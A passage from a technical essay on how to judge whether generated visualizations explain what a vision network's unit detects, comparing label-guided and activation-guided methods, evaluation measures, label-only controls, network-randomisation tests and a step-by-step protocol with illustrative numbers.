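An explanation based on activation would call this a dog feature and miss its effect on cats. The last two rows differ in both strength and suppressing feature, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the result fits the predicted link.

Mazur and colleagues also avoid the problem that inactive neurons have zero relevance. They divide up a neuron's input before the step that sets negative values to zero, so the contribution of a unit that keeps the neuron off stays visible.

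A unit's role can also depend on timing. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of FLUX's four denoising steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

### Why a label score answers neither question

To find out what a unit detects, researchers need its activation on many images, including pairs that differ mainly in the property they suspect. They also need to change the unit's value on images where it is normally active, keeping the input fixed, and measure how the output changes. The weights alone are enough to determine a unit's effect on the output only in the last layer.

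A label score from the unaltered network does neither job. It can rise because of features that the unit ignores, as it did in the shark experiment, so it is a poor guide to detection. It can't establish use either, even in combination with the unit's activation. Suppose two units, A and B, respond identically to every image, and consider two classifiers that differ only in their weights for "remote control":

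| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Change in the logit when A goes from 4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Second classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two classifiers have the same activation for A and the same class probabilities on every possible image. Any generator guided by those two scores will therefore produce the same images for both, however much weight it gives the label. But only the first classifier uses A, and detecting this difference requires inspecting the weights or intervening on A.

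Ablating one unit at a time can fail too. If a later neuron takes the larger of units A and B, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both would. A similar difficulty arose in the genomics simulations when two units had patterns that nearly always occurred together. The procedure needed far less data to detect that a pair carried information than to identify which of the two units did.

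## Which measurements separate mechanism from label

Researchers who add a label score to a unit's objective and researchers who refuse to both need some way to judge the finished images. Many of the usual measures can't settle their dispute, because they are themselves label scores or activation scores. Two bad explanations make this easy to see: a picture made from the class name alone, and a noise pattern that excites the unit strongly. A good measure would reject both. Most of the answers in this table are inferences from how each measure works:

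| Measure | What it measures | Would a label-only image pass? | Would high-activation noise pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation reached | The unit's response to the image | Only if the class happens to excite the unit | Yes |
| IntActEval | How strongly a method's images activate their target | Only if the class happens to excite the unit | Yes |
| Distance from natural images | How much two sets of images differ | Mostly | No |
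| Accuracy of the explained classifier | Whether that classifier assigns the image to the class | Often | Yes, if the noise targets that class |
| Class score from another classifier, such as CLIP | Whether a different network recognises the class | Yes | No |
| Image quality without a reference image | Whether the picture looks sharp and natural | Yes | Usually not |
| Clarity ratings by people or AI models | Whether a set of images has a visible shared concept | Yes | No |

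Each measure alone gives high scores to noise, to pictures that match only the label, or to both. Combining activation with clarity works better because noise scores low on clarity and a label-only picture usually doesn't activate the unit. But images generated with guidance from both scores still score high on the combination, such as the shark images Zhou and colleagues made to demonstrate object drift.

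### Activation as the definition of faithfulness

Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *IntActEval*, define a faithful visualization as one that maximises the activation of its target. They compared five versions of gradient ascent on seven convolutional networks. One used no regulariser, one added Gaussian noise to the image before each step, and the others penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, transformed the image slightly at each step, or did both. The unregularised version and the one with Gaussian noise were the most faithful on all seven networks.

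Those two versions also tend to produce less recognisable images than the other methods. Gathers and colleagues don't count this against them, because they think an unrecognisable image shows that the network has learned less recognisable features, and that a regulariser that makes the image look nicer also limits the activation. They report that plausibility and faithfulness do not appear to be correlated.

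This is a reasonable way to test an optimiser, but a poor definition of faithfulness for anyone who wants to understand how a unit responds to photographs. Gathers and colleagues accept that photographs score badly because they can't reach such high activations, and conclude that photographs are less faithful. But their measure ranks static above photographs, while participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment predicted a unit's responses better from photographs than from synthetic images.

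Gathers and colleagues also object that an image generator's extra layers make the picture an explanation of a slightly different model. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can run the finished picture through the original network, without the generator, and measure the unit's activation. The generator may still have added content that the unit ignores, which an activation score can't detect.

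Görgün and colleagues use activation more informatively in their tests of VITAL. They used CoSy's AUC measure to compare generated images for 90 hidden neurons of a ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. VITAL scored 0.56, MACO 0.26, and a standard baseline that optimises the image's frequencies 0.31. With these photographs as the control, a score near 0.5 is arguably ideal, because it means that the generated images activate the neuron about as much as the photographs do. Görgün and colleagues treat higher scores as better, but a score of 1 would mean that every generated image activated the neuron more than every photograph did, which static can achieve.

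### Class scores from two different networks

For class outputs, Görgün and colleagues measured how often the explained network assigns an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP does. These are their results for ResNet-50. DeepInversion is a method that optimises the class score while matching statistics of the network's features, and it normally generates 64 images together:

| Images | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
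|---|---|---|
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | 100% by selection | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100% | 4.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Frequency baseline | 21.3% | 6.7% |

In both DeepInversion rows, ResNet-50, the network being explained, assigns the target label to every image. CLIP assigns it to fewer than half of the images in one row and almost none in the other. The explained network's own classification is therefore a weak test of these images, and CLIP's score can help catch those that exploit the peculiarities of a single network.

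The CLIP classification score can't detect when an image comes from the class label rather than the unit's mechanism. Görgün and colleagues write 80 phrases for each class, such as "a photo of a {label}", average CLIP's embeddings of them, and find the class whose average is closest to the image. A text-to-image model prompted with "a photo of a hen" produces almost exactly the kind of image that scores well. For one vision transformer, VITAL's images scored 68.2% and correctly classified photographs scored 64.8%, probably just because the generated images are more typical of their class.

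The CLIP score can change even when the network and the class output being explained stay the same. In one check, Görgün and colleagues corrupted some of the photographs that VITAL uses as references for a class. As the corruption increased, CLIP's score for the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, although ResNet-50 still recognised at least 99.8% of them. Only the reference photographs, which VITAL selects by class label, had changed.

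Distance from natural images has a different weakness, because the result depends on the network used to measure it. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features a network computes for two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. For DenseNet-121 classes, DeepInversion's images have a lower FID from photographs than VITAL's when DenseNet computes the features (0.20 against 0.27), but a higher one when ResNet-50 does (93 against 79). DeepInversion optimises its images to match the explained network's feature statistics, so a distance based on that network's features is probably biased in its favour.

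### The label-only control

The most useful number for interpreting a class score is the score of images that never involved the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues provide it with their test of class-name prompts, which they repeated with three other kinds of prompt. These are the average numbers of images, out of 100, that the robust ResNet-50 assigned to the target class, for the 15 classes with only spurious features and the 15 with only core features:

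| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| The class name, as in "a picture of a tiger" | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| A description written by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER's optimised words | 63.00 | 87.86 |

On the core classes, the bare class name scores within 1.5 points of the prompts that DEXTER optimised against the classifier. Anyone who knows the name of the class can therefore get 86 of DEXTER's 88 points, so only the margin over this class-name control can count as evidence about the classifier. Without the control, the score of 88 would have looked like strong evidence that the images capture what the classifier has learned.

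On the spurious classes, the margin is 20 points. This fits the idea that the classifier relies on surroundings that the class name doesn't always bring up, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Scores vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of 39 and 31 points, so a 20-point difference over 15 classes is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Both prompts used the same classes, so comparing the scores class by class would give a more precise result.

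Comparing by class would also reveal exceptions that the averages hide. All five top features for "dog sled" are spurious, but the bare name still scored 98 out of 100, presumably because Stable Diffusion draws snow and dogs around a sled even when the prompt doesn't mention them. "Patio" scored 100 and "baseball player" 98. Among the core classes, "magnetic compass" scored only 6. The label-only score therefore doesn't establish whether the classifier relies on the object or the background.

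Sometimes the optimised prompt becomes the label. In one run for "patio", DEXTER's search started from an unrelated word, passed through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace", and ended at "patio". Such an explanation correctly describes what the classifier accepts, but it adds nothing to the class name.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran this comparison on class outputs. For a hidden unit, researchers should also record how strongly the label-only images activate it. If pictures made from the word "hen" reach 90% of the target activation, the unit probably responds to something common in pictures of hens. If they reach only 5%, something other than the unit's response to such common features must account for any hens in an explanation.

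A similar control has proved revealing for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a prediction. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested such maps on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed the highlighted patches first and measured how quickly the network lost confidence, so a lower score is better. They then rebuilt the class-specific maps without class information, by averaging each map over all the classes:

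| Method | With class information | Without class information |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM lost about four fifths of its lead over random order and fell from joint first to near the bottom. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific maps comes from access to class information rather than from the explanation mechanism itself. Averaging may also have damaged the maps in other ways, and the study covers one network with 57% accuracy. Still, comparing a method that uses the label with one that doesn't is unfair in the same way when the explanations are generated images.

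### Clarity at equal activation

Zhou and colleagues separated activation from clarity by first matching the methods' activations on 100 SAE features, then comparing how the images looked. EnergyDPS led on both automatic quality measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, although at a later layer its QualiCLIP score was barely above MACO's (0.428 against 0.427).

They also showed each method's four images for a feature, in a two-by-two grid without the method's name, to four people and two AI models. The raters described the concept that the images shared and scored its clarity on the same four-point scale as in the pilot with neurons:

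| Method | Mean activation | Human score, as reported | Human score, all four raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The reported human averages match the averages of only three of the four raters' scores. Including the fourth rater reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer but leaves EnergyDPS far ahead, and all four raters ranked it first. Its lead varies widely between raters. One gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77.

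These ratings measure only clarity. The raters didn't see the photographs that activate the feature or have any other information about it, so they couldn't tell whether the concept was correct. Four pictures of hens generated from the word "hen" would probably earn a 4. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the raters' descriptions of each feature differed, and they differed least for EnergyDPS. This agreement doesn't show that the concept is correct either, because raters would also agree about the four pictures of hens.

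The only evidence of faithfulness in this comparison is therefore the matched activation, which rules out pictures that leave the feature inactive but doesn't rule out label guidance. The shark images also reached high activations, and a grid of clear sharks would do very well with the raters, so label-guided images might win the comparison if they were entered as a new method. Zhou and colleagues' main evaluation can't detect the problem they warn about in their theory.

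The raters' descriptions could help to fix this with little extra work. A researcher could give each description to a new person or a language model, ask them to predict the feature's activation on unseen photographs, and compare the methods by how accurate the predictions are. The unseen photographs should include some that activate the feature weakly or moderately. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the inputs that activate a unit most, which makes the results unreliable.

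The label problem arose in Görgün and colleagues' own study of 58 people. In one task, participants saw a class name and rated how well an image reflected it. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this task has the largest built-in bias, because participants are given the answer. In another, participants described an image in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. This removes the hint, but a picture based only on the label would still score very well. For hidden neurons, participants compared the images with photographs that activate the neuron. This is a better test because the photographs are selected by the neuron's activation. However, VITAL builds its images to match patches selected in the same way, so some resemblance is guaranteed.

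### Changing the network above and below the unit

A more direct test is to change part of the network and generate the images again. Two predictions can be inferred from the definitions of the two scores, since only the label score depends on the layers above the unit.

Replacing the layers above the unit should not change an activation-guided explanation. The function s(x) and its gradient stay the same, so EnergyDPS with the same random seed should return the same image apart from rounding errors. An easy way to test this is to shuffle the classifier's outputs so that the output named "hen" gives the probability that used to belong to "bell pepper". Images guided by log p(hen|x) should then start to show peppers.

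Re-initialising the layers below the unit, which means replacing their trained weights with random ones, should change the explanation. If the images still show wire mesh afterwards, the mesh can't have come from anything that the unit had learned. The two tests together distinguish several kinds of explanation:

| Source of the images | New layers above the unit | Random layers below the unit |
|---|---|---|
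| The unit's activation | Same images | Different images |
| The activation and the classifier's label score | Different images | Different images |
| The activation and CLIP's rating of a prompt | Same images | Different images, but the prompt's content stays |
| The class name | Same images | Same images |
| Static optimised for the unit | Same images | Different images |

The two tests should be used together. A label-only picture never depended on the network, so it survives any change to the upper layers, and only randomising the lower layers exposes it. Neither test can reject static, because static does come from the unit. Rejecting it requires checking the path the unit's activation takes through the earlier layers, with a check like the one Geirhos and colleagues proposed.

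The third row matters for the shark experiment. Changing the classifier's upper layers has no effect on the label score when a second network supplies that score. The equivalent test is to keep the same unit and change the prompt. If a prompt about sharks produces sharks and a prompt about peppers produces peppers, with the unit at the same activation, most of the content comes from the prompt.

A method that really uses only the activation should pass the first test easily, so the test is mainly useful for finding places where the label has entered by another route. When Carnemolla and colleagues prepare DEXTER's reports, they keep only the images that the classifier assigns to the target class. If a researcher generated images from a hidden unit's activation and then applied the same filter, the published set would depend on the label even though the objective didn't.

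Randomising the lower layers takes more care:

- An SAE learns from the activations of a trained network, so its features may stay at zero when the layers below are random. One solution is to randomise only a few layers at a time. Another is to study an ordinary channel instead.
- The scale of the activations will change. The researcher should match percentiles, for example by aiming for the level that one photograph in 1,000 exceeds, and not the original number.
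- Units in an untrained network can still respond to simple properties such as colour. The images should therefore show something different after the change, but they needn't become meaningless.
- A diffusion model will keep drawing natural-looking pictures whatever the unit does, so image-quality scores may hardly move.

According to Poolpol and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues introduced sanity checks based on randomisation, which showed that saliency methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters or labels. A heatmap that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't explain what the network has learned, and the same reasoning applies to a generated image.

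### Photographs and units that give the label away

Some tests use images for which the unit's activation and the label don't match. For a unit labeled "hen" that is suspected of detecting mesh, a researcher could collect images of rabbits behind mesh and of mesh kitchen strainers, which all activate the unit strongly, and images of hens without mesh, which all activate it weakly. People can then judge, or a similarity model can measure, which group the generated images resemble more. Images that explain the unit should be closer to the rabbits and strainers, and images that show only the label should be closer to the hens. This test is an inference, though it uses the same contrast as a prediction test with well-chosen pairs. Neither test works for a unit that responds to a single class.

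Units with a known function allow an even stricter test, because the researcher knows the right answer before generating an explanation. Published examples at the output layer include Nguyen and colleagues' classes of altered photographs and the face classifier that Carnemolla and colleagues trained with a gender bias.

For hidden layers, researchers could create a unit with a known correct explanation by training a small linear detector for wire mesh on a middle layer's activations. Half the training photographs in every class should contain mesh, so that no class name predicts the answer. The detector's output then serves as the unit, and its correct explanation is mesh. Researchers would first need to test the detector on new photographs, in case it has learned to detect something else, such as fence posts. They could then generate images for the unit with several values of the label weight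 η and record the value at which viewers switch from answering "mesh" to answering "hen". This would measure how much label guidance can be added before an explanation misleads people.

### Why the criteria disagree

These tests will sometimes give conflicting results, as the published scores already do. Over Zhou and colleagues' 100 features, MACO scores better than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP, but DiffExplainer scores much better on NRQM. Choosing one measure as correct or averaging them may not resolve the conflict.

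Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that disagreements of this kind often have a different cause. They study explanations that give each input feature an importance score or select the features that supposedly matter, and they prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how well the prediction holds up when only the selected features remain. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction suffers when those features are missing. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a hen probability of 0.90, and two explanations select different parts of it:

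| Selected part | Probability with only this part | Probability without this part |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Feathers | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Mesh is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the probability falls by 0.40 when only the mesh is kept and by 0.70 when only the feathers are kept. Feathers are the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the probability by 0.35, while removing the mesh lowers it by 0.10. Both results are correct, because the two metrics measure different properties of the same classifier.

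Shanklin and colleagues describe any faithfulness criterion by three choices: which inputs it compares, what counts as a favourable response, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but an importance score or a selection of features doesn't by itself specify a claim about the model, so evaluators have to supply one before they can check it.

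Their analysis covers neither generated images nor tests that alter the network, so applying it here is an inference. But a picture of wire mesh is even less specific than a list of important features. It could mean that mesh excites the unit, that nothing else does, that mesh appears in the photographs that activate the unit most, or that the unit helps the classifier recognise hens. High activation on a few images of mesh supports only the first. The choice of comparison images also matters, since a mesh explanation can do well against random photographs but poorly against other photographs of fences. An average can also hide a failure that affects a fifth of the images.

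Averaging measures of different things gives a score with no clear meaning, in which a high CLIP score could make up for a unit that never responded. Averaging would help if each measure were a noisy reading of the same quantity, because the errors would partly cancel. For attribution methods, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) more sensibly reports external and internal faithfulness as separate scores.

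Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a criterion based on how the explanation will be used. Their main example is the notice that US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. The rules and purposes of these notices support some choices but leave others open. For generated images, the use determines how to treat the label. An auditor who wants to know what makes a classifier output "hen" can reasonably judge images by the class score, as long as the label-only control is included for comparison, but someone who wants to know what a hidden unit detects can't judge them that way.

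### A protocol for one unit

Suppose a researcher is studying an SAE feature in a middle layer of an ImageNet classifier. The photographs that activate it most strongly mostly show hens behind wire mesh, and two colleagues disagree about whether it detects the mesh or the hens. All the results below are invented.

1. Write down the claim before generating anything: "This feature responds to wire mesh, whatever is behind it." Fix the pooling rule, the generator and the target activation. Here the target is 12, the average for the feature's strongest photographs.
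2. Generate 50 images in each of four ways: without guidance, from the class name alone, from the activation alone, and from the activation and the label score together. Tune the last two to the same activation.
3. Measure the activation and the class prediction for every image. Ask people who don't know the source of the images to record whether they see mesh and whether they see a hen.

| Image set | Mean activation | Classified as hen | Shows mesh | Shows a hen |
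|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Class name alone | 2 | 94% | 16% | 100% |
| Activation alone | 12 | 18% | 96% | 20% |
| Activation and label | 12 | 98% | 92% | 98% |

4. Compare the rows. Mesh is rare without guidance and nearly universal once the activation guides the images, so the generator isn't the main source of it. Adding the label raises the share of hens from 20% to 98% without raising the activation, so the label is responsible for most of the hens in the last set.
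5. Shuffle the classifier's outputs and repeat the two guided sets with the same random seeds. The activation-only images should be identical to the originals. In the other set, the hens should give way to whatever class now has the name "hen".
6. Randomise a few layers below the feature, reset the target to the matching percentile and generate again. The share of images with mesh should fall towards 2%. If it stays near 96%, look for an error in the procedure before interpreting any of the pictures.
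7. Compare the activation-only images with new photographs that activate the feature, using the path check on the layers below it. This guards against images that reach an activation of 12 by an unusual route.
8. Show the activation-only images to one group of viewers and the class-name images to another. Ask both groups to choose between a rabbit behind mesh and a hen in the open, and between two hens of which only one is behind mesh. The first group should do well on both kinds of pair. The second should usually be wrong on the first kind and close to chance on the second.
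9. If the claim is also about how the classifier uses the feature, set the feature to zero on photographs of hens behind mesh and measure the change in the "hen" logit. No picture can replace this step.
10. Publish the results separately, with the label, its weight η and examples from all four sets. Steps 3 to 8 can support the statement "this feature detects wire mesh". The statement "the classifier uses this feature to recognise hens" also needs a clear drop in step 9.
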